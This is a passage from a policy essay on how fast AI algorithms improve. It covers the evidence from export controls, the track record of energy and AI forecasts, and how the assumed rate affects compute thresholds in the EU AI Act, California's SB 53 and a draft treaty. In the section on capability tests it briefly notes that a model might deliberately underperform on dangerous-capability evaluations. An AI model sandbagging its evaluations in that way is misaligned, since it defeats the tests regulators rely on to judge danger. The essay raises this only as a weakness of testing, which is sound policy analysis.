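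American developers with far more chips also had reasons to save compute. Josephson reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that every frontier developer regularly finds efficiency gains, many of about 1.2× and occasionally one of about 10×. Companies then use the compute they save to train better models. Nobody can tell how much of DeepSeek's efficiency would have come without the controls, because there was no similar developer free of them to compare it with.

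Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, come closest to such a comparison, measuring Chinese researchers against American ones. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for six kinds of work that respond to limited compute, and counted contributions by authors in each country every quarter to the end of 2025. They then measured how the gap between China and the United States changed from the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. China's output rose relative to America's in work on compressing models, adapting them with little compute, running them efficiently and fitting them onto small devices.

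This fits induced innovation, but the measure is seriously flawed because Jin and colleagues compared numbers of papers rather than shares, and China's total output of AI research was growing faster than America's. If each country starts with 1,000 papers a quarter, 100 of them about efficiency, and China's output doubles while the share stays at a tenth, the gap in efficiency papers widens by 100 although no researcher has changed direction. The data also start in 2022, so they include only two quarters before the baseline, too few to show whether the gap was already widening.

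The areas of growth that Jin and colleagues name mostly concern running or adapting a finished model. Training efficiency was one of their six categories, but they do not list it among these areas. Using models more efficiently is valuable to Chinese companies, but it does little to lower the training compute needed for a given capability, which is what a compute threshold depends on.

They also counted how often developers copied repositories of language-model code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, in the weeks around four American policy announcements. Copying rose by 0.143 per repository each week among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. They inferred the country from the time of day, a crude method. DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the last announcement, in December 2024, which could have increased copying by itself. Copying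 also measures the adoption of existing models rather than the discovery of new methods.

Jin and colleagues describe their findings as associations, which seems right. Scarcity probably did steer some Chinese research towards using less compute. There is no good evidence that it raised the overall rate of algorithmic progress, and a developer that found scarcity helpful could have rationed its own chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

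### An experiment that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomise the amount of research labour, which would allow a direct measurement of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

A version aimed at the policy question could use three groups of similar teams. The first keeps its normal compute, the second gets a tenth of it, and the third gets a tenth of it and 4.5 times the staff. If the elasticity is 2.58 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, the third group's research effort should match the first group's. At 0.89 it should reach about 29 percent, and at zero 10 percent. Cutting compute without adding staff would be much less informative, because the predictions for the three elasticities are closer together.

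To detect induced innovation, the experimenters would look at what kinds of ideas the teams with less compute pursued and whether those teams did better than the formula predicts. They would have to retest the best ideas from every group in much larger runs, because small tests miss gains that appear only with more compute. That makes the experiment expensive and limits it to a few companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI agents in place of human staff. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

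Even a well-run trial of compute limits would last months and cover a few teams, which could still use ideas from colleagues with plenty of chips. A worldwide limit would remove that help and last for years, so the trial would probably understate how much such a limit slows research. It might also understate how much innovation the limit provokes, since researchers need time to change what they work on.

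A change in US export policy may provide a rougher test. In January 2026, the United States moved exports of H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). If scarcity was steering Chinese research toward saving compute, the share of papers on that topic should fall as more chips arrive. Jin and colleagues' data end just before the change, so extending their series, using shares instead of counts, would be an easy first step.

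## Whether earlier models underestimated progress

Past forecasts justify assuming a higher rate of progress only if they were usually too low. If they erred in both directions, the modeller should widen the range and leave the middle where it is. Energy modellers have decades of old forecasts to check, but AI forecasters have only a few years of scored predictions, few of which concern algorithms.

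### What modellers expected of solar power

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared 2,905 projections of the cost of building solar power systems with what happened between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams using integrated assessment models, the kind that inform the IPCC's reports. On average, they had costs falling by 2.6 percent a year, and all were below 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6 percent, but the actual cost was about $20.

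The modellers have a partial defence, because they call such figures projections, not forecasts, meaning that they describe what would follow from a set of assumptions about policy and technology. But Way and colleagues found that costs stayed well above the real ones even in the scenarios with the strictest climate policies and the fastest innovation.

The figure of 2,905 overstates the strength of the evidence. Each team ran its model many times with similar cost assumptions, so the record is closer to nine mistakes than to thousands. The nine were probably not independent either, since the teams read the same research and used similar methods. Still, the mistakes were all in the same direction, which Way and colleagues attribute to how the models work.

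Modellers often project costs with Wright's law, under which building solar panels makes later panels cheaper. In a model with perfect foresight, the cheapest plan may then be to build enormous numbers at once, faster than factories and installers could manage. To prevent this, modellers add a deployment limit, which caps how fast production can grow, and a floor cost, below which the price can never fall.

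Suppose a panel costs $100, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, and the modeller sets a floor of $40. The cost reaches the floor after about four doublings. After seven, the real cost would be $21, but the model would still use $40. Panels then look too expensive to compete, so the model also underestimates how many people would buy. Such constraints can only make solar power look more expensive or slower to spread. Modellers set many floors between 1997 and 2020, and real costs repeatedly fell below them. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for any floor and use none.

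Coppens and colleagues cite a learning rate of 32 percent for solar panels. By a rough calculation, a 15 percent yearly fall in cost at that rate requires cumulative production to grow by about 34 percent a year, while a 2.6 percent fall requires growth of only about 5 percent. Solar generation had grown by an average of 44 percent a year for three decades, so the projections implied either a sudden slowdown in solar construction or a much lower learning rate than the record showed.

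The ceiling on algorithmic efficiency in *GATE* works like a floor cost. Some limit must exist, since nobody can train a capable model with no computation, but a modeller who sets it too low will underestimate progress in every run. In October 2026 a single result overturned one assumed limit on algorithms, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes the result. It does not measure training efficiency, so it gives a modeller no new value for the ceiling or the rate.

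### Forecasts with error bars

Way and colleagues keep Wright's law but drop the cost floors and estimate how wrong each forecast is likely to be. That estimate depends on how fast and how erratically the technology has improved and how many years of data exist. Researchers had already tested this method on 50 technologies by giving it only the data available up to a chosen past year, forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead and comparing the forecasts with actual costs. Across roughly 6,000 such forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

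A simplified version shows where the error bars come from. Suppose a technology improves at a constant average rate, but each year also brings a random shock of typical size s. An analyst who estimates the rate from m years of data and forecasts τ years ahead will typically be wrong by

s × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root is the sum of the future shocks. The second is the error in the estimated rate, which grows faster because the same error recurs every year.

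Suppose AI's algorithmic efficiency has tripled in an average year over ten years of data, and the gain in a typical year differs from that average by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. (The 1.8 is invented, because nobody has a good yearly series.) The formula then gives a best forecast of a 243× gain over the next five years, with a 95 percent interval from about 10× to 5,700×. A third of the variance comes from not knowing the average rate. Published estimates of that rate disagree for other reasons too, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

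Way and colleagues' own results show the same effect of short records. Most later costs for solar power, wind power and batteries fell inside the 95 percent intervals. Forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from electricity, were less accurate because their record was short and erratic, but the method had given them wide intervals.

The test was easier than real forecasting in that Way and colleagues supplied the actual later production figures for these four technologies, so the method had to predict only cost. Nobody in 2010 knew how many solar panels China would build. Still, a forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010, which used the older version of Wright's law without error bars, came much closer than any projection from the large energy models of the time.

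Asking experts does not seem to solve the problem. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared energy specialists' predictions about six technologies with forecasts from formulas based on time or production. The formulas' ranges contained the actual 2019 costs much more often. But both the experts and the formulas underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies, probably because government policies and markets had changed the energy industry during the period. A method with no floor costs can therefore also underestimate progress if policy speeds up a technology after the data end.

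### Technologies that stayed expensive

Solar power is an unusual case. Way and colleagues classify the great majority of technologies as ones whose costs, after inflation, have stayed about the same. Oil companies have become much better at finding and extracting oil, but they have also used up the deposits that were easiest to reach, so the price has hardly moved. Operators have captured carbon dioxide commercially for 50 years, mainly to push more oil out of old wells, but the cost has not fallen. Nuclear power has become more expensive.

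Fast growth alone does not show whether a technology will get cheaper. Nuclear power spread in the 1970s about as quickly as solar power, wind power and batteries have spread recently, yet only the newer technologies got cheaper as they grew. A forecaster in 1975 who classed nuclear power with the improving technologies would have expected too much progress. Way and colleagues acknowledge that they chose technologies with strong, well-documented trends, but their success in forecasting these does not help a modeller judge whether a new technology will improve in the same way.

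Climate modellers have also overestimated progress. The IPCC's scenarios projected that energy intensity would fall in the early 2000s, but it rose. The models that overestimated the cost of solar power also relied on huge amounts of carbon removal, which needs capture technology that has not become cheaper. The two assumptions may be connected, since if solar power is expensive in a model, the emissions cuts have to come from somewhere else.

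*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, finds errors in both directions in the current scenarios. An S-curve describes technology adoption that grows quickly at first and slows as it approaches a ceiling. Analysts who fit S-curves to early data tend to put the ceiling too low, and can still do so when they have data for 30 percent of the curve.

The early years reveal little about the ceiling, as the standard logistic curve shows:

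yearly growth = k × (1 − share/ceiling)

Suppose a technology's market share follows a logistic curve with a growth parameter, k, of 40 percent a year. When its share is 1 percent, it grows by 38 percent a year if its ceiling is 20 percent of the market and by 39.5 percent if its ceiling is 80 percent. Ordinary fluctuations in sales are larger than that difference, so early sales can't reliably show where the ceiling is. An AI modeller trying to infer the limit of algorithmic efficiency from about a decade of data has a similar problem.

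Wagenvoort corrected for the bias and compiled 120 historical growth records to see how adoption usually proceeds. The resulting median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, which is comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today and higher than nearly all the scenarios in the IPCC's latest assessment. The median for wind power is about 5 trillion, lower than many of those scenarios. The 90 percent interval for solar power runs from 13 to 470 trillion, a 36-fold range even with careful use of the historical record.

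Choosing solar panels or nuclear power as the comparison for AI algorithms therefore determines much of the forecast. Other algorithms may be a closer match. From 1996 to 2017, the time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on the same hardware halved about every 13 months, a gain of 1.9× a year. An informal reading of an older study of six kinds of algorithm gives halving times of 13 to 36 months, or gains of 1.3× to 1.9× a year. Both estimates appear in the best-known AI forecast that underestimated algorithmic progress.

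### The biological-anchors forecast

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could train an AI system as capable as a person. Her report used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to guess how much compute that would take, including the computation in a human brain and in all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then projected when growth in effective compute would meet that requirement. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post reviewing her forecast, reports that most current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

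According to the post-mortem, Cotra predicted both spending on AI and the price of compute quite well. Her large error was assuming that algorithmic progress would add about 30 percent a year to efficiency. Epoch AI later estimated 200 percent, a tripling each year. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of her forecast.

Cotra's main source was an OpenAI study of six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The last needed 44 times less compute than the first to reach the accuracy of a 2012 model, so the compute required halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7× a year. Cotra chose a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can optimise directly than on general intelligence, which nobody had yet trained a system to have. She also thought a general system might need progress on several separate problems. She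 added that some readers would adjust the rate upward instead.

Her judgement accounts for less of the error than her source does. On a logarithmic scale, 1.7× is about 31 percent of the way from 1.3× to 3×. The remaining 69 percent comes from the image study, which tracked a level of accuracy that had already become easy. Later research on computer vision found that the compute needed for harder levels falls much faster. A modeller who extended the measured trend without adjustment would still have estimated far too low a rate.

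According to the post-mortem, effective compute was forecast to grow 3.6× a year but actually grew 10.7×. Over five years, those rates compound to 605× and 140,000×. The post also gives 3.6× as Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute alone, so one of the two uses may be a mistake. If both are correct, algorithms account for about 77 percent of the error, again on a logarithmic scale. If the forecast was really for 2.5× a year, their share falls to 57 percent, which still makes them the largest single cause.

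The 3× is an estimate, and researchers have since argued for both higher and lower figures. If the MIT team's 2.1× is right, Cotra's error was much smaller. The study of developers' private methods implies only 1.4× a year for gains that all developers shared, which is close to what she assumed. Ho's 10× would make her error much larger. Outsiders can measure the cost of a solar panel directly, but they judge a forecast of algorithmic progress against another uncertain estimate.

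Tom Davidson's 2023 model built on Cotra's work by letting AI speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model and got about 2030, as Astral Codex Ten reports. Underestimated algorithmic progress explains only part of the shift to 2030, although the post suggests that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast very close. Faster growth in compute and algorithms together moved Crox's starting date of about 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from cutting the effective compute required for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, on the grounds that AI systems could already do a small share of AI research.

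Unlike Cotra, the roboticist Hans Moravec overestimated algorithmic progress in his compute-based forecasts. He predicted in 1988 that AI would match people by 2010, when computers would be about as fast as the brain, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). His method in effect assumed that researchers would have suitable algorithms as soon as the hardware was fast enough, but they did not.

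Given what anyone knew in 2020, a range of rates for algorithmic progress would have helped Cotra more than a better single number. Her model let readers change its assumptions, but it used fixed values for algorithmic progress and gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety group Apollo Research, argued two years later that she should have treated the rate as a distribution that changes over time.

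### Scored forecasts since 2024

More recent forecasters have been tested within a year or two. Epoch AI scored the predictions of 421 people who took a survey about AI in 2025. Most of them worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These are the median answers for the end of 2025:

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
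| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
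| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. Their worst error was on revenue, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With the correct figure and the two- to threefold growth that many respondents expected, the forecast would still have been far too low, at most about $19 billion.

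Longer-range forecasts did worse. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent in September 2026. He also guessed that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 23 percent by the end of 2026, but it was already 53 percent at the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026.

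Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors, and neither concerns a particular algorithm. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. On a steady logarithmic trend, if one step doubles a score from 2 to 4 percent, an equal step from 10 percent takes it to 20, not 12. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate.

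Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting political questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. However, Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers may turn out too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

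The best-known aggressive forecast overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised that to about 75 percent, meaning a year of predicted progress took 16 months. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, and its valuation was lower.

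Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress in 2020 but came third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey. Even so, her January 2026 predictions in Planned Obsolescence were out of date within two months.

### Which errors were about algorithms

These scores do not measure algorithmic efficiency. A benchmark score depends on algorithms, but also on training compute, data, how much compute the model uses to answer and how hard developers work on that test. Revenue depends on customers as well. Of the forecasts above, only Cotra's and Davidson's contain an explicit yearly rate of algorithmic progress that anyone has scored. Their rates were close, so the direct evidence that AI modellers underestimate algorithmic progress is roughly one forecast compared with a disputed number.

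The other misses are at best indirect evidence about algorithmic progress. Scores could rise faster than expected because algorithms improved, because spending grew, or, as Todd found, because forecasters misjudged how scores respond to steady improvement. The revenue misses show that forecasters underestimated demand. Growth forecasters should take that seriously, but it is no reason to raise the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

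Accurate predictions of test scores can hide an error about algorithms in the same way. Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to grow fourfold in a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute stays flat and algorithms improve 12-fold, the predicted scores will be right, but the forecast for algorithms will be four times too low. Something like this may have happened in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo guess that no leading developer had done a substantially larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, while scores on most tests kept climbing. They are very unsure of this, because developers no longer publish how much compute they use.

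Adding a fixed correction for past underestimation is risky. A modeller who triples the assumed rate because Cotra's was too low by a factor of 2.3 would be correcting an error that later modellers have already fixed, since most now start from 3× or more. A forecaster could learn more by publishing separate predictions, with error bars, for training compute, algorithmic efficiency and test scores. Outsiders could then check the test-score predictions right away, and the other two whenever developers disclosed their compute.

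## What the assumption does to compute thresholds

Lawmakers can use a compute threshold to find the few largest models at any time, so that officials examine the most advanced systems first. They can also use one to mark a level of capability they consider dangerous, so that nobody trains such a model without oversight. One number can serve both purposes on the day a law passes, but after that each purpose needs a different number.

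Suppose the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP when the law passes, and lawmakers set the threshold at 10^25. They want to cover every run at least a tenth as large as the largest, and they also think that dangerous capabilities begin at 10^25 FLOP with current methods. If the largest run then grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, they need these thresholds:

| Years after the law passes | Largest run (FLOP) | Threshold that still covers the largest models | Threshold that still marks the same capability |
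|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, a threshold still at 10^25 would be 64 times too low to single out the largest models and 27 times too high to mark the capability it was set to catch. Officials would be dealing with many ordinary models, while a developer could train a dangerous one without having to notify them.

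Only the last column depends on algorithms. A better method that every developer adopts improves all their models and leaves the ranking by compute unchanged. A regulator who only wants to cover the largest models therefore needs a forecast of compute and can mostly ignore algorithmic progress. Secret methods are the exception, because a developer with a big enough lead can match the best models with a much smaller training run. Researchers have found gaps of up to 61× between developers.

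Most of the wording in the EU's AI Act fits a threshold meant to identify the largest models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act gives no date for the comparison, so the group of models it covers should change as the frontier advances. The European Commission also describes updating the threshold as a way to keep identifying the most advanced models. But Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the number, and these matter far more for a threshold meant to mark a level of capability. The article's other example is more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler think this may reflect a misunderstanding, since more efficient chips don't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more dangerous.

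### How the rules change the number

| Rule | Threshold | How the number changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission must amend it when necessary, and decides when that is |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A state department gives advice every year, and the Legislature decides |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025 | 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute | Only by new legislation |
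| US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 | 10^26 operations | The Secretary of Commerce updates it regularly, as needed |
| US export rule of January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Partly automatic, rising with the best openly published model |

Nobody appears to have used any of these procedures to change a number.

The EU has come closest to updating its compute threshold for systemic AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi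 (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 floating-point operations within months. The published text of Article 51 of the AI Act still sets the threshold at 10^25.

The threshold now has consequences because the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

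Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would bring it back toward the compute used to train the largest models, but move it further from the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability. If efficiency has tripled each year since negotiators agreed the Act in December 2023, a 10^25 FLOP training run in December 2026 would match a 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP run using 2023 methods. With a threshold of 10^26, developers could use the equivalent of up to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods without triggering the presumption.

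The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if the model falls below the compute threshold. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Designation is the main protection against small, efficient training runs, but it requires evidence of what a model can do, which is hard to get before the model is trained.

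California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions. Only the Legislature can adopt a change, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

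Lawyers and legislators have given different reasons for updating SB 53. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the yearly review as a response to cheaper compute and rising investment, which could bring more developers under the law than legislators intended. But the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. A department would raise the threshold to address the first concern, and lower it or add another test to address the second. The revenue rule eases the first concern but worsens the second, because a small company with excellent algorithms faces only the lighter duties even if it passes 10^26.

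In November 2026, California also announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards use the same definitions, an outdated threshold will exempt developers from them as well as from reporting.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This provision could cover some models that better methods keep below a compute threshold, but only those derived from a larger model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

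The American export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would have required licences to send abroad the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, since there is little point in controlling a model weaker than one anyone can download. Better algorithms would therefore have loosened the rule whenever a developer used them in an open model. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. President Trump had already revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025.

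### Adjusting for efficiency

A regulator can keep a compute threshold tied to the same capability by dividing it each year by the estimated gain in efficiency. Heim and Koessler treat that as the fastest the threshold should fall. Suppose efficiency triples in a year, but better defences mean that a model needs twice as much effective compute to be equally dangerous. The threshold should then fall by a third instead of two-thirds.

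A threshold lowered to fit this year's algorithms also covers older models that developers trained with the same compute but worse methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, suggests that regulators might have to add a rule about when a model was developed, which would complicate the law considerably.

Another version would count each developer's effective compute, so that a company with better methods reaches the threshold sooner. This would catch the secretive developer that a uniform adjustment misses, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. A regulator would have to choose a measure of performance. A model's ability to predict text improves smoothly with compute but is a poor indicator of harm. Tests of dangerous abilities are more closely related to harm,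 but their scores can jump suddenly and they are easier to game. Outsiders would also need access to proprietary methods to check a developer's effective compute. Heim and Koessler think companies could use the measure internally, for example to decide when to run safety tests.

Timing is a further problem, because developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance but cannot predict the efficiency of its new algorithms nearly as accurately. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, and Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know one to three weeks before training starts. They can calculate compute by multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, within about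 6 percent of a detailed calculation.

### Following the largest model

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than models with fixed capabilities, mainly because officials can examine only a limited number of models. They would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year, allowing for a doubling of compute between reviews. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

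A regulator could also make the threshold adjust automatically, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the largest known run. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could then influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company could raise it for everybody by announcing a huge run, or hold it down by keeping the run secret. Companies would also find it hard to plan, since a rival's announcement could change their legal duties.

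A moving threshold also stops covering any given capability sooner than a fixed one does. Suppose again that the largest run is 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25. If the threshold is fixed, a developer can match today's best model without crossing it once efficiency has risen tenfold. If the threshold rises fourfold a year with the largest run, a developer can do so once the growth in efficiency multiplied by the growth in the threshold reaches tenfold.

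| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fixed threshold | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 10× | 1 year | 7 months |
| 50× | 7 months | 5 months |

At every rate in the table, a relative threshold is likely to cover every model with today's best capabilities for little more than a year, and usually less. That may be enough if the purpose is to learn about new dangers early and prepare for them, but it is a poor way to keep a particular capability out of unregulated hands. Erben and colleagues accept this and would deal with the spread of older capabilities through other regulation, lowering the threshold only as a last resort.

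They also note that their approach could fail if algorithmic efficiency grew faster than training compute. In 2025 they thought, with high uncertainty, that compute was still growing faster. If Anson Ho's best guess of 10× a year is right, efficiency is already growing about twice as fast as compute.

### Using compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely. Developers of models above it would notify the government and test the models, and the results would determine which safeguards the law requires. A government could demand some precautions, such as securing the weights, as soon as a training run crosses the threshold, and drop them if the tests showed little danger. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, has also published an argument for treating thresholds as an initial filter.

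Capability tests have weaknesses that compute does not share. Officials can run them only during or after training, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Companies might also pick easy tests, or a model might deliberately underperform. Combining compute thresholds with tests works because FLOP can be counted early and easily, while tests give better information later.

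Using compute as a filter reduces the harm from assuming too much progress, since a developer caught unnecessarily has to file a notice and run tests but may still release its model. Assuming too little progress is riskier because a model that never reaches the threshold never gets tested. A regulator therefore has good reason to plan for a rate of progress near the top of the plausible range. The staff available for assessments limits how high a rate it can plan for, though officials could still collect notices from many developers and examine only a few models closely.

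### What each error costs

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, and a regulator sets a notification threshold there and lowers it every year to match an assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If the regulator assumes 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, the threshold after two years is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, while the capability takes only 10^23. A developer could use up to 11 times the compute the capability requires without having to notify anyone.

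If the regulator assumes 10× progress and the actual figure is 3×, the threshold falls to 10^23, although the capability still takes 1.1 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines already use 10^23 to indicate that a model is general-purpose, because developers typically use about that much compute to train models with a billion parameters. Nearly every general-purpose model in Europe would then count as a systemic risk. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten of them at that speed could reach about 10^23 in a year, so the rule would cover many university laboratories and start-ups.

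Overestimating algorithmic progress would certainly burden small developers. Underestimating it could do far more harm to the public, but only if the model is dangerous. If the threshold triggers a duty to notify, the burden of covering too many developers is modest. If it triggers a ban, an overestimate would stop harmless work, and enforcement would mean inspecting people who own ten chips.

The uncertainty also supports a simple threshold that regulators rarely change. With one, companies know in advance whether the law applies to them, and Erben and colleagues report that the two standard ways of estimating a run's compute differ by at most a factor of two. Adjusting the threshold based on Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year could add more error than it removes, and would give companies a figure to dispute in court. Training runs last two to six months, so a sudden change could also bring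 a model under new rules halfway through its run.

This is a strong case for a stable reporting threshold aimed at the largest models, because algorithmic progress hardly affects that purpose. It is weaker for a threshold meant to mark a capability, because keeping that threshold fixed assumes zero progress. The measurements are much stronger evidence against zero progress than for any particular rate. Officials could keep most of the predictability by announcing changes in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing non-binding ranges for future thresholds to help companies plan.

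The assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects enforcement even when the compute threshold is fixed. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, because the developer may have underreported the compute used. An inspector who used last year's algorithms as the standard would suspect any developer that had found a better method.

### Restricting research to protect a cap

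The draft international agreement by Aaron Scher and co-authors (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. As Barnett summarises it, governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went only there. Rival states would verify each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

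As better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train dangerous models, governments would have to lower such a cap and monitor smaller clusters. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, a run of 10^22 FLOP could match today's 10^24 run after two years. To keep the same protection, governments would have to reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100 chips to a fraction of one chip, which would require them to supervise almost everybody who owns an AI processor.

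The agreement would therefore restrict research as well, including work on more capable general-purpose methods and on training one model across many separate sites. Scher and his co-authors try to slow algorithmic progress by law so that governments do not have to keep up with it. A frozen-technology baseline is a poor forecast elsewhere, but here it describes what the policy is meant to achieve.

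It is doubtful that governments could achieve that. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. He thinks it helps that few people can advance the frontier, since rivals might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. If AI systems can do the research, rules aimed at people will achieve much less. A modeller who assumes the restrictions work perfectly would underestimate how low the cap must go.

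### Compute spent after training

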